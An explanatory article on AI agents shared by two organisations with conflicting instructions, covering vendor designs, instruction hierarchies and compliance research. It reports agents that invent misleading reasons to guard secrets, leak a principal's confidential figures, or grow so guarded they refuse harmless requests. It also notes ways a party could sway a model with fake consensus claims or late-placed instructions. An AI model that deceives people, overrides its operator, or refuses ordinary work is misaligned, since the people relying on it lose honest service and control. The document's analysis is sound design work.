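# AI agents shared by organisations with conflicting policies and instructions

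## What it means for one AI agent to serve several organisations

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as search, e-mail and databases. Companies first gave agents to their own staff. They now also put them into channels, meetings and projects shared with customers, suppliers and partners, so people from two or more organisations talk to the same agent. Each organisation has its own instructions, data rules and duties of confidentiality, and none can give orders to the others. When these conflict, the agent will still do something, even if it only stays silent, so the organisations would do well to decide beforehand what it should do.

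Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, share a channel with an AI agent. Alder makes industrial equipment in Germany, and Birch, in the United States, supplies it with parts. Alder has told the agent to answer delivery questions fully and to delete project data after 30 days. Birch forbids the agent to promise a delivery date without a manager's approval and requires it to keep records for three years. The companies are still negotiating the price. The agent has learned from Birch's files that Birch would accept as little as 82 euros a unit, and from Alder's files that Alder has budgeted 100.

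An Alder engineer asks when the next batch will arrive. Birch's production schedule shows 14 March, but no Birch manager has approved that date.

### Operators, principals and mandates

Alder and Birch are both *operators*, meaning organisations that deploy an agent and write standing instructions for it. *Standing instructions*, which engineers often call a system prompt, are text that an operator supplies in advance and that applies to every conversation in its scope. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, points out that operators are often absent during the conversation. There may be nobody from Birch available to explain what it meant by "promise".

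A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. The word comes from the law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of a standard summary of American law, describes agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. AI researchers have kept the ideas of acting for someone and under someone's control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, adds that the principal is also the party to whom the agent's actions are ultimately attributable.

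Operators are normally principals, and Anthropic also counts the users who talk to Claude as principals. It distinguishes both from people Claude does not work for, such as the other party in a negotiation. Claude should be honest with these people and consider their interests, but it does not represent them.

An agent's *mandate* from an operator is everything that operator has authorised, required and forbidden the agent to do, including the operator's data rules. A mandate can include more than the standing instructions. For example, Birch's three-year rule might be in a records policy that nobody pasted into the agent's prompt, but Birch would still expect the agent to follow it. The channel is a *shared space*, which is any channel, chat, meeting or workspace with members from more than one organisation. The messaging service Slack sells such channels as Slack Connect.

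### Where two companies' rules can meet

A language model works from the text that the surrounding software gives it each time it runs, which engineers call its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists standing instructions, available tools, outside data, the message history and notes that the agent saved earlier as parts of the context. The model then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool. The software carries out any such request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the task ends. An agent can therefore become subject to two companies' rules in several ways. Both companies may have written standing instructions, or one company's rule may be a standing instruction while the other's arrives in a chat message or in a contract that the agent has just opened. A tool may log in with Birch's credentials while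 an Alder employee makes the request. A note that the agent saved while helping Birch may come back into the context later, when it is helping Alder.

Some of these places give a company more control than others. Anthropic tells administrators that in Claude Tag, the version of Claude that works inside Slack, connected tools determine what the agent can do, while instructions and memory shape how it does it. If nobody connects the agent to Birch's order system, it cannot confirm an order there, whatever anyone types. An instruction not to promise dates, however, protects Birch only to the extent that the model follows it.

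*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers normally train models on exchanges with a single user. The usual conversation format has one slot for the system's instructions and one for the user. When several people speak, software typically puts all their messages in the user slot, with a name in front of each. Reid and colleagues list single-user training as a risk factor because models trained this way do not reliably keep different parties' information separate.

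Contradictory instructions also occur within one company. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that its staff, reading transcripts of their own coding sessions, found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, though it had to think a little more. But this approach depends on there being one user with one intention. Alder and Birch have conflicting intentions, so an agent could understand both perfectly and still not resolve the conflict.

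### Three kinds of clash

If Alder meant "answer fully" as permission to share whatever the agent knows, the engineer's question about the next batch sets that permission against Birch's prohibition. The agent does not have to use a permission, so it can hold back the date or ask a Birch manager first without breaking either company's rule, though Alder has to wait for its answer. Often the agent can do better by saying something like "The schedule shows 14 March, which Birch has not confirmed." It then makes no promise, and this may be as full an answer as anyone could honestly give.

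Birch might not be content with that sentence. Reid and colleagues warn of organisations that use the same word with different working meanings, which could easily happen with delivery dates. An Alder planner may book a crane based on a date that Birch's staff regard as a forecast. Alder may also have meant its instruction as an order, so that holding anything back counts as a failure. The delivery question then becomes harder and more like the one about records.

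On day 31, Alder's rule requires the agent to delete project files and Birch's requires it to keep them. Doing nothing, which was safe for the delivery date, now breaks Alder's rule, and no choice of wording can satisfy both rules for a file they both cover. The companies might discover that "project data" and "records" mean different files, or agree that each will keep its own copy on its own terms, but the agent cannot settle these matters for them. An agent that wrongly keeps a file can still delete it on day 40, while a wrongly deleted file may be gone for good. That is a decent argument for waiting when in doubt, though an agent that always waits will always favour Birch, and Alder may have had good reasons for choosing 30 days.

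The price is a different sort of problem, because the two companies' rules are compatible as written. Birch wants its minimum of 82 euros kept secret and Alder wants the same for its maximum of 100, so an agent that says nothing about either figure obeys both companies. But keeping one company's secret conflicts with being useful to the other. Any price from 82 to 100 euros suits both companies better than no deal, which leaves 18 euros a unit to divide. Every euro one company gains, the other loses, so if Alder learns Birch's minimum, it will offer 83.

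An agent can give such a secret away without stating it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a used-car sale in which the seller asks 15,000 dollars, would accept 12,000, and has told her agent to reveal neither that minimum nor her eagerness to sell. The agent may state the minimum outright. It may also give way when the buyer threatens to leave, remark that the seller seems motivated, or draft an advertisement that includes the concession. Birch would lose money in the same way if the agent told Alder that "there is some room on price". An agent can also become so guarded that it refuses the seller's own harmless requests, such as a summary of her notes.

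Even a proposal that looks fair can reveal each company's private figure to the other. Suppose the agent suggests 91 euros, and both companies know that this is the midpoint between their figures. Alder can double 91 and subtract its own 100 to get Birch's 82. Birch can use the same method to get Alder's 100.

Li and Shi's agent has one principal, so we know whom it should protect and from whom. We don't know this for an agent that serves both Alder and Birch. If Alder asks, "What is the lowest Birch would take?", the question is an attempt to extract a secret when the agent serves only Birch, but a reasonable question from a client when Alder is also a principal.

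Keeping secrets also makes it harder for an agent to be honest, because others may ask for its reasons. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company in which personal agents divided up work for four employees. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague after repeated harassment. When another agent kept asking why they wanted a different task, these two could invent a reason, reveal the secret, decline to explain, or give in and take the task. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, all running on models whose weights anyone can download, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, though nobody had told them to deceive. Disclosure fell from 71% with no confidentiality instruction to 1% with the strictest, but most runs ended with the work unassigned.

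The experimenters had deliberately ruled out easy solutions, including handing the decision to somebody else, and all the employees worked for one company. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often agents mislead people in ordinary business. But an agent serving several organisations can face the same predicament. If Alder asks why the agent advises against offering 80 euros, the agent can't give the true reason without revealing Birch's secret.

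### Three arrangements

How much of this trouble lands inside a single agent depends on whose agent it is.

Suppose Birch alone sets up the agent, and Alder's staff talk to it as outsiders. The agent runs under Birch's account, so Birch is the *installing organisation*. Claude Tag, which companies can already buy, will answer another company's staff in a Slack Connect channel if the installing company's administrators allow it. Anthropic advises those administrators to treat the channel's instructions and notes as available to the other company. In this arrangement, only Birch has written standing instructions. Alder's 30-day rule reaches the agent only if someone at Alder types it into the channel or shares a document that contains it, and Alder's budget reaches it only if someone at Alder accidentally reveals it.

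The status of Alder's people in that channel is not entirely clear. Under Anthropic's constitution, a person's role in the conversation decides whether Claude should treat them as an operator or a user. An Alder engineer asking about the next batch looks like a user, whom Birch's agent is there to help, but an Alder buyer pressing for a lower price looks like the other party in a negotiation. The same person could act in both roles.

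Alder and Birch might instead each bring their own agent. In *MPAC*, a proposed set of technical rules for coordinating such agents, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) call a session "multi-principal" when two or more independent principals each have at least one agent in it and none has authority over the others' agents. This arrangement eases much of the difficulty, because Alder's agent holds only the 100 euros and Birch's only the 82. Alder's agent can also delete its copy of the project data after 30 days while Birch's keeps its own for three years, although Birch's copy will still contain messages that Alder's people wrote. The remaining disagreements are between the two agents, and Qian and colleagues stress that no single person or agent can impose a resolution. The principals must agree, or have accepted an arbitration policy or an arbiter in advance. The agents may also be unable to talk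 to each other. In a Slack Connect channel, for example, one company's Claude does not reply to the other's.

The last possibility is a *joint agent*, which both companies commission together, each as a principal. The original case, with two mandates and two secrets in one agent, is of this kind. An agent that holds both price limits can tell at once whether a deal is possible, which neither company can know alone, and one that sees both firms' schedules can spot a late part before it stops a production line. The drawback is that all three clashes arise within one system, with no common superior to settle them. A joint agent also falls between what Reid and colleagues call "singular governance", in which one organisation controls every agent, and "federated governance", in which several organisations follow shared rules but each governs its own agents. Neither Alder nor Birch governs a joint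 agent alone, so the shared rules would have to cover the agent itself.

Joint agents are probably still rare. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. They found in mid-2026 that companies seldom deliberately connected agents to one another, even internally, and that they limited the agents that dealt with outsiders to narrow tasks under strict controls.

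## How workplace platforms decide whose settings apply

Messaging platforms had to handle two companies' rules in one channel before they added AI agents. For ordinary messages, Slack gave each company control over what its own people write. Control over an agent is harder to divide, because a single answer may draw on both companies' messages and files. Vendors have mostly either placed each agent under one company's settings or kept agents out of shared spaces.

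### How Slack Connect divides a channel

Each company in a Slack Connect channel keeps some of its own settings. Slack applies a company's retention period only to the messages and files that its own members sent. Only people from the company that sent a message can edit or delete it. A company that uses Slack's key-management service encrypts its own members' messages with its own keys. The channel can have a different name in each company, and it can be public in one and private in another. Up to 250 organisations can share a channel, according to Slack's guidance for developers.

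For chat messages, this removes the clash between Alder's 30-day rule and Birch's three-year rule, because Alder's messages disappear after 30 days while Birch's stay. But by the second month the channel contains Birch's answers without Alder's questions, which may not be the record Birch's policy was meant to keep. Birch can keep the questions by exporting the channel before they are deleted, since Slack includes the other company's messages in exports. Alder's retention setting would not delete those copies. On Enterprise plans, a company's compliance software can also read everything in the channel, but it can edit or delete only that company's messages.

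The two organisations do not always have equal control. If Birch invites Alder's people to a channel with permission only to post, Birch alone can set a custom retention period for it.

Slack leaves most decisions about apps, including AI agents, to the people who build them. An app that Birch installs receives messages from Alder's people as well as Birch's, along with data that lets the developer identify outsiders. Slack does, however, let only people at the company that installed the app use commands that begin with a slash. Alder would have to install the app separately to use them, and the channel might then contain two copies of the same bot. Otherwise, Slack mainly advises developers to make their apps reveal less in shared channels by default, ask for confirmation before sharing sensitive internal data with a partner, and check who is pressing a button.

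### Claude Tag in a channel shared with another company

Anthropic released Claude Tag in beta on 23 June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes it as "multiplayer", with everyone in a channel sharing one Claude. Administrators can give Claude instructions and tools for the whole organisation, for one Slack workspace or for a single channel. In an ordinary internal channel, Claude inherits the instructions and tools set for the workspace and the organisation.

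Claude works in channels through service accounts, which belong to the agent and not to any employee. Its access depends on the channel and, as Anthropic puts it, "never changes based on who asked". This makes the agent predictable inside one company. In a channel with outsiders, this rule would give an Alder engineer the same tools as a Birch manager, so Anthropic reduces the agent's access for the whole channel.

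Suppose an organisation called Birch uses Claude Tag and shares a channel with another organisation, Alder. At first, Claude doesn't answer anyone there and posts no notice explaining why. Before Claude will answer, a Birch administrator has to change a setting from "Restrict" to "Channel only", which Alder cannot do for them. If someone from Alder adds Birch's Claude to a shared channel that has no setting of its own, Anthropic's software sets that channel to "Restrict".

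Once Birch has switched it on, Claude has much less to work with than in Birch's internal channels:

- It does not load instructions, connections or code repositories from the workspace or the wider organisation.
- Its memory consists only of the notes it has kept about this channel.
- It cannot search Birch's workspace, look up people or read other channels.
- It cannot publish web pages or set up scheduled tasks, and tasks that somebody scheduled before Birch shared the channel stop running.
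- It does not continue threads from before the sharing, though people can start new ones.

The channel's own instructions and notes stay in place. So does any "bundle" (a package of credentials, tool connections and repositories) that an administrator attached directly to the channel, whether before or after Alder joined. Alder's people could therefore gain access to a bundle from an old internal project without anyone at Birch intending it. Anthropic tells administrators to check a channel's bundles and memory files before sharing the channel or turning Claude on. Administrators can also prepare a bundle specifically for Slack Connect channels, which is the only kind that a shared channel inherits.

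This reduction protects Birch's data, but it can also remove Birch's safeguards. Suppose Birch has put its ban on promising delivery dates in the workspace's instructions, intending it to apply everywhere. The ban will not load in the channel with Alder, where a promise could do harm. If an administrator has connected the production schedule to that channel, Claude could tell the Alder engineer that the batch will arrive on 14 March, and nothing in its instructions would forbid this. Birch would have to repeat the ban in the channel's own instructions, in words that it does not mind Alder seeing. That is easy for a rule about delivery dates, but it would not work for an instruction that mentioned the 82 euros.

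Alder's people can ask Claude questions by mentioning it or replying in a thread it has joined, and they can use the tools that apply in the channel. If Birch has connected its order system through an account that can change orders, an Alder engineer could ask Claude to change one. Claude's requests to most outside systems go through what Anthropic calls Agent Proxy, which checks them against the administrator's rules and adds the password or key. The model never holds these credentials, so Alder's people cannot get them from it. But the proxy does not make the tools safe for outsiders to use. The order system's log will show the change under Claude's service account, so Birch would have to find the Slack thread to learn who asked for it. Connecting an account that can only read orders would be safer.

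Claude reads and changes the notes for anyone it answers, including people at Alder, the other company. An Alder planner who misunderstood the schedule could ask Claude to note that its dates are confirmed, and Claude might rely on that note weeks later when answering someone else.

In other respects Anthropic gives the installing organisation more control than its partner. While automatic replies are on, Claude may respond to messages from Birch's people that do not mention it. Outside threads it has joined, Claude can read similar messages from Alder's people but does not treat them as requests. Birch's people can mute or restart Claude with typed commands, while Alder's can only call up the help text.

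Birch may want Claude to work in the channel without taking requests from Alder. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, Birch can limit Claude to people with a suitable role, but this also excludes any of its own staff who lack the role. The equivalent restriction on the cheaper Team plan does not always work in Slack Connect channels, so a Team customer that wants to block requests from outsiders has to turn Claude off there. Claude does not answer in group direct messages that include someone from another company, and no setting changes this.

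If Alder also installs Claude Tag, the channel will have two Claudes, which do not reply to each other. Claude does not reply to other companies' bots in the channel either, but it reads what they post. A person can reply to a bot's message, mention Claude and get an answer that takes the message into account. People therefore have to start each exchange between agents, which at least prevents two agents from triggering each other's replies.

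Anthropic has different rules for a channel that connects several workspaces of one Slack customer. Slack's Enterprise Grid lets a large organisation run many linked workspaces, perhaps one for each subsidiary. If all the workspaces in the channel belong to the same Claude organisation, meaning one Claude account with its own plan and administrators, Anthropic applies that organisation's general settings and does not load instructions, memory or bundles from any particular workspace or the channel. In Slack Connect, the channel's own settings apply instead of the organisation's general ones. The difference makes sense because linked workspaces under one Claude organisation have a common authority, which Alder and Birch lack.

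If the workspaces belong to different Claude organisations, Claude posts a refusal, and no channel setting can override it. As a result, two subsidiaries of one group that each have their own Claude organisation get no help from Claude in the channel they share, even though two unrelated companies in a Slack Connect channel can each have their own Claude.

### Exclusion, one company's rules, or an agent each

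Some other vendors exclude the agent from spaces with outsiders. Others let the organisation that installed the agent govern it but limit what the agent or the outsiders can do, as Anthropic does. A third design gives each company its own agent, and the agents work in parallel.

Channel Agent, a preview feature in Microsoft Teams, answers questions about a channel and drafts status reports. Microsoft does not support it in channels or other conversations with external participants, and the agent will not answer questions about its own channel in a meeting or chat that includes them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* reports a trial in which the agent declined to answer once it detected outsiders in a shared channel. The reviewer called the limitation "a real deal breaker" because the companies most likely to pay for Microsoft's AI usually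 work with guests or shared channels.

OpenAI also keeps its assistant for company channels, @ChatGPT, out of Slack Connect. According to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, the assistant ignores Slack guests, who are outsiders with accounts in a company's workspace. The guidance has no rule about outsiders in Teams, where @ChatGPT is also available. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack*, which covers a separate product for agents that customers build, does not mention Slack Connect. A company that wants to exclude outsiders from these products should first test whether outsiders can use them.

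Excluding the agent from a shared space prevents it from breaking either company's rules there. However, the agent then cannot help with the joint work the space is for, and employees may copy messages into an internal channel and ask the agent about them there.

Facilitator, Microsoft's note-taking agent for Teams meetings, writes notes during the meeting and summarises decisions and open questions. The notes can include what external participants say, but Microsoft does not let those participants see them. Suppose that Birch hosts a meeting and an Alder engineer says that late March would probably be fine. Facilitator may record this as a decision, and Alder's people will be unable to read or correct the note. Birch cannot instruct Facilitator to treat Alder's remarks with more care, because Microsoft does not allow any customisation and Birch's administrators can only allow or block the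 agent.

SAM, an agent from the marketing-software company Surface, follows the installing organisation's rules, as Claude Tag does. It answers questions about marketing data, such as how many potential customers filled in a form last month. By default, it takes questions only from the company that installed it. If an outsider asks one, SAM explains this and says that somebody at the installing company can open the channel to outsiders. Only the installing company's people can use the command that does this, and another command closes the channel. SAM also lists all open channels so that administrators can find any they have forgotten.

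According to Surface's *Slack Connect Channels*, outsiders cannot approve a change to the company's data, teach SAM anything, start a background job or schedule a task, even in an open channel. When someone presses a button, SAM checks which company that person belongs to.

SAM and Claude Tag therefore restrict different things. Anthropic limits what Claude Tag can reach, then lets both companies' people use what remains. Surface limits what outsiders can do, so an Alder planner could not leave a mistaken note in SAM's memory. But Surface does not say that it narrows the data SAM can read in a shared channel, and it advises customers to open only channels where they want the other company to question SAM. A product could apply both limits, which would protect the installing organisation better than either does alone.

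Neither product can hide its answers from people in the channel. Alder's people can read what SAM tells Birch there, even when Birch has not allowed them to ask SAM questions in the channel. If a Birch employee carelessly asks about profit margins there, limits on who may ask will not stop Alder's people from reading the answer.

Slackbot, Slack's own assistant, is closer to the parallel design. It works for an individual employee. According to Slack, it bases its responses only on information that the employee can view in Slack and on other sources that the employee's company has connected. Slack does not give a separate rule for Slack Connect channels, but its general rule implies that an Alder engineer and a Birch manager could each ask their own Slackbot about the channel they share. Slack has announced that people will also be able to bring Slackbot into a channel conversation.

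Parallel agents let each company keep its own instructions and files, but they may describe the same conversation differently. Alder's agent might summarise a thread as a commitment to deliver on 14 March, while Birch's agent describes that date as a forecast. If the summaries are private, the companies may not notice the discrepancy until the batch is late.

The table compares the products in spaces that include another company's people.

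| Product | Who may ask | Whose instructions load | What it can reach | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag in Slack Connect, once switched on | Anyone in the channel, unless the installing organisation restricts it | The installing organisation's, from that channel only | The channel, its notes, the tools that apply there and web search | The installing organisation's administrators |
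| SAM | The installing organisation's people; anyone in the channel once it is open | The installing organisation's; outsiders cannot teach it | The installing organisation's Surface data | The installing organisation's people can close it to outsiders' questions |
| @ChatGPT in Slack Connect | Nobody; OpenAI does not support it there | None there; the administrator's in internal channels | Nothing there; connected company tools in internal channels | The installing organisation's administrators |
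| Channel Agent | Nobody while outsiders are present | None while outsiders are present | Nothing while outsiders are present; otherwise the channel, its meetings and added sources | Administrators of the company that runs it |
| Facilitator | Meeting participants, though Microsoft has no stated rule for outsiders' questions | None from customers | What people say in the meeting; outsiders cannot see the notes | Administrators of the company that runs it |
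| Slackbot | Each employee asks their own company's Slackbot | That company's and the employee's | What that employee can see in Slack, and connected sources | Each company's administrators, for their own staff |

### Two companies' instructions in one agent

None of these six products has a documented way for two companies to write standing instructions for the same agent with equal authority. If Alder and Birch wanted a joint agent, they would have to build one or adapt a product designed for a single operator.

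Slackbot comes closest, through a feature that Slack (2026) announced in August. Companies can write "skills" for Slackbot, which are step-by-step instructions for particular tasks. A skill's author can now create a link that lets somebody at another company copy it. In Slack's example, an agency shares a skill with a vendor in a Slack Connect channel, and the vendor adapts its copy without gaining access to the agency's systems. By default, staff can send skills to other companies and accept skills from them, but each company's administrators can block either.

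Birch could use this to give Alder a skill for handling delivery dates, with a step that asks a Birch manager to confirm the date. Alder's Slackbot might then have both Birch's procedure and Alder's own instruction to answer fully. Alder would still be the only operator of its Slackbot, so if the two conflicted, it could edit or delete its copy of the skill without asking Birch.

In Claude Tag, Alder's people could also ask Birch's Claude to write Alder's 30-day rule into the channel's notes. Claude would then have rules from both companies in its context. But the note would not be a standing instruction from Alder, and anyone in the channel could ask Claude to change it. The note also could not make Birch's systems delete anything.

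### What the other company cannot control

When Birch installs an agent in a channel it shares with Alder, Alder gets no settings page for it. Anthropic states that if both companies use Claude, each company's settings control only whether its own Claude answers. Alder's administrators can turn off their own Claude but not Birch's.

Alder's people also cannot avoid the agent by refusing to talk to it. Birch's Claude can read their messages as context even if nobody mentions it, and the limits on who may make requests do not limit whose messages it reads. If someone at Alder complains about a late part or hints at Alder's budget, Claude could use that when a Birch employee later asks for help in the channel.

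Alder also cannot fully control how long the agent keeps what it has learned. Alder's Slack settings delete its messages after 30 days, but they do not delete Claude's notes or the transcripts of its work, which are separate records in Birch's Claude organisation. Removing Claude from the channel does not delete the notes, and they become available again if somebody adds it back. Birch's administrators can delete both notes and transcripts by removing the channel's settings page, if the software offers that option, or by disconnecting the whole workspace. They may also have set a period after which inactive transcripts expire. Alder's people can ask Claude to remove something from the notes, but this will not erase the transcripts. If Claude has quoted one of Alder's messages in a reply, Alder cannot delete that reply either, because it came from Birch's side. Birch may still have a legal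 duty to delete the information.

Slack's own AI features depend less on stored copies. Slack says they retrieve only the data needed for each task, from what the employee can access at that moment, and that the language model does not store this data in a database or on disk. A deleted message should therefore no longer appear in a search. However, an employee may already have saved a summary of it, and Slackbot has a memory that employees can build up.

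Some agents that read a shared channel are not visible in it. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* describes a connection that lets employees use their own ChatGPT accounts to search and summarise any Slack conversation they can access. A Birch employee could use it on the channel with Alder even though OpenAI does not support @ChatGPT there. Teams has a similar connection, and OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app and setup in ChatGPT* includes steps for signing in with an account that has guest access to another organisation. A Birch employee who is a guest in Alder's Teams could then ask ChatGPT about conversations that Alder hosts, if the permissions that administrators have approved allow it.

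Alder might try to bar AI from the channel. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases and lists* describes a setting that lets Enterprise customers keep a channel's content out of AI search answers and Slackbot responses. Slack presents it as a control over channels and content in the customer's own organisation, so it may not bind Birch's Slackbot. It is even less likely to affect an agent from another vendor that Birch has installed. Alder can ask Birch to restrict its agents and put the request in a contract, but it will have to rely on Birch to comply. Until Birch has restricted them, it would be safer for Alder's buyers not to mention the 100 euros in the channel, even to one another.

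## Why ranking instructions does not settle a dispute between equals

Suppose Alder and Birch do build a joint agent. Its language model will already rank conflicting instructions by source, because model makers train their models to do so. The maker's rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and text that the agent merely reads comes last. This ranking works well when an operator and a user disagree, but it helps much less when two operators of equal standing disagree.

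### The chain of command

OpenAI (2025) sets out a ranking of this kind in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It calls the ranking the chain of command and gives it six levels:

1. **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** further OpenAI rules, which it can vary by product or by the user's age, for example.
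3. **Developer:** instructions from the customer who builds an application on the model, which is roughly the operator.
4. **User:** requests from the people who use the application.
5. **Guideline:** OpenAI's weakest defaults, which give way to a hint. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.
6. **No authority:** tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

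Each message reaches the model with a role attached, and the role determines the message's rank. The application assigns the roles, so whoever writes the software for the joint agent decides whether Alder's text counts as a developer's instruction or a user's.

OpenAI asks the model to collect every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranking one, looks like a mistake, or is "superseded by an instruction in a later message at the same level". The last rule suits a single speaker, because someone who asks for a formal e-mail and then for a friendly one has changed their mind.

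The rule very probably still applies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the ranking in the August 2026 revision. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with its predecessor and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the October version of the Model Spec, a preference the model has inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, summarises the order within a level as explicit before implicit, then later before earlier.

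### If both companies are operators

Suppose the software passes each company's standing instructions to the model as a separate developer message. The agent should first look for a reply that follows both sets of instructions, since OpenAI wants models to follow every instruction that applies. For example, "The schedule shows 14 March, which Birch has not confirmed" might satisfy both.

But suppose Alder's planners tire of that sentence, and Alder tells the agent to give one firm date without reservations. Birch still forbids any promise a manager has not approved. The engineer has to wait for a manager if Birch's message comes later, but gets a promise of 14 March if Alder's does.

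The outcome depends on the order in which a programmer loaded two files. A program that loaded them alphabetically would put Alder's file first and Birch's last, so Birch would win every such clash, including the one over records.

Once the companies noticed this, each would have a reason to write last. Alder could resend its instructions whenever Birch revised its own. Birch could add that no later message may change its rule, and Alder could then declare that sentence void. Each would also have a reason to turn its vaguer wishes into explicit orders, since an explicit order overrides an inferred preference regardless of which came first. The instructions would become longer and blunter without bringing the companies any closer to agreement.

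Birch's secret would also be at risk. Alder could later tell the agent to answer all price questions from all available files, which would contradict Birch's instruction to keep the 82 euros confidential. The model might still refuse to reveal the figure, perhaps because Alder's message looked like a mistake, but Birch's instruction would not outrank Alder's.

If the programmer instead pastes both companies' rules into one developer message, the later-message rule does not directly apply. The model has to work out what the message's author wanted, and this message has two authors. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. That should help when somebody has expressed a wish badly, but Alder and Birch have expressed their conflicting wishes quite clearly.

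The agent could also ask what to do. According to KIberblick, OpenAI now wants models to state their assumption or seek clarification when a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that automatically pays invoices checks with the user before paying into a changed bank account. It would be sensible to ask a Birch manager about 14 March, but if the agent asked both companies on day 31 whether to delete the project files, it would probably get the same two answers it already has.

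When its own root-level principles conflict, OpenAI uses a different tie-break and has the model do nothing. Alder and Birch could adopt this rule, but an agent that always waits favours Birch.

### If one company is the operator and the other a user

When Birch is the operator and Alder's people are users, Birch's rule takes precedence in every real conflict. The agent should not give the Alder engineer a firm date, even if the engineer asks last, repeatedly or in capital letters.

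The engineer might not even get the cautious sentence. OpenAI tells models to respect the purpose of a higher-ranking instruction as well as its wording. If the agent infers that Birch does not want customers to plan around unapproved dates, it should probably not disclose the 14 March date. Mowshowitz also notes that the October version adds a line against getting round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so the agent should not have a calendar tool send Alder an invitation for 14 March.

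If Alder is the operator instead, its demand for a firm date outranks anything a Birch manager types. The agent promises the engineer a date, and Birch, which has to make the parts, has no say in it. The answer is now the opposite, although the question and the production schedule haven't changed.

This protection covers only what an operator has put in its standing instructions. Software usually treats everyone in a shared channel as a user, including the operator's own staff. Suppose Birch is the operator but hasn't put its ban on sharing delivery dates in those instructions. A Birch manager types "no delivery dates in this channel, please", and an hour later the Alder engineer types "ignore that, I need the date". Both messages have user rank, so the agent follows the engineer's because it came later. Birch can prevent this by adding the ban to its standing instructions, or by stating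 there that only its managers may set rules for the channel.

OpenAI is comfortable giving developers wide latitude because it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. That argument is weaker here. The Alder engineer uses Birch's agent because Alder buys Birch's parts, and changing suppliers over an unhelpful agent would be drastic.

### If the other company is a third party

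If Alder's instructions reach Birch's agent only in an e-mail, a contract or a web page, they have no authority, and the agent should treat them as information. OpenAI has a good security reason for this rule, since anyone can hide a malicious instruction in a web page for an agent to read.

An agent that reads Alder's demand for a firm date therefore learns what Alder wants but does not have to comply. If the engineer's question also arrives by e-mail, the agent has no duty to answer until someone at Birch asks it to. It can tell that Birch employee about 14 March, and the employee can decide what to tell Alder.

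A higher-ranking instruction can give a document authority. Birch could tell the agent to handle Alder's files as Birch's contract with Alder requires, and the agent would then have to follow Alder's 30-day rule. But Alder would be relying on Birch's instruction, which Birch could withdraw without telling Alder.

The conversation format has no role for a second operator with its own area of authority, so a programmer may have to label Alder a "user" or a "third party". Neither label accurately describes a company that has jointly commissioned the agent.

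### How well models follow the ranking

This section has so far assumed that the agent always obeys the ranking. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that they often did not. The experiment used 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. Each task came with two incompatible formatting instructions, for example to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. The instruction with priority was in the system message, where operators' instructions usually go, and the other was in the user's message. The researchers used six pairs of instructions and tested each pair both ways round, which made 1,200 test cases. They also ran longer, more realistic versions of the prompts.

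Given one formatting instruction at a time, the models followed it in 75% to 91% of cases. When two instructions conflicted, the worst model, Qwen-7B, followed the higher-ranking one in 9.6% of cases on average, and the best, GPT-4o mini, did so in 45.8%. Forceful wording often helped. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised GPT-4o's rate on the short prompts from 47% to 64%, but barely changed Qwen-7B's. The models seldom pointed out the contradiction. Llama-70B did so most often, in 20% of its responses, and Qwen-7B did so in 0.1%. Alder and Birch might therefore never learn from such an agent that their instructions clashed.

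Geng and colleagues then put both instructions in a single user message and attributed them to sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority. The table shows how often three models followed the instruction from the higher-standing source, counting only responses that satisfied exactly one of the two instructions.

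| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

All three framings had more success than the official roles on every model, but some of these successes were modest. Because each instruction appeared on both sides, a model that ignored the framing would have scored about 50%. Qwen-7B scored only 54% for the chief executive, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often than the chief executive. Only the appeal to consensus clearly moved all three models in the intended direction.

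A company could exploit this. Alder might write that nine out of ten logistics experts insist on firm dates. That claim would give it no more authority over the agent, but it might sway a model like these. Putting its instruction last might help Alder less, since Geng and colleagues found that the order of the instructions made little difference in the framing tests. However, those tests used a single message, so they do not show how a model handles messages from two operators in sequence. They also covered only formatting and single exchanges, so the results may not apply to decisions such as whether to delete a customer's files.

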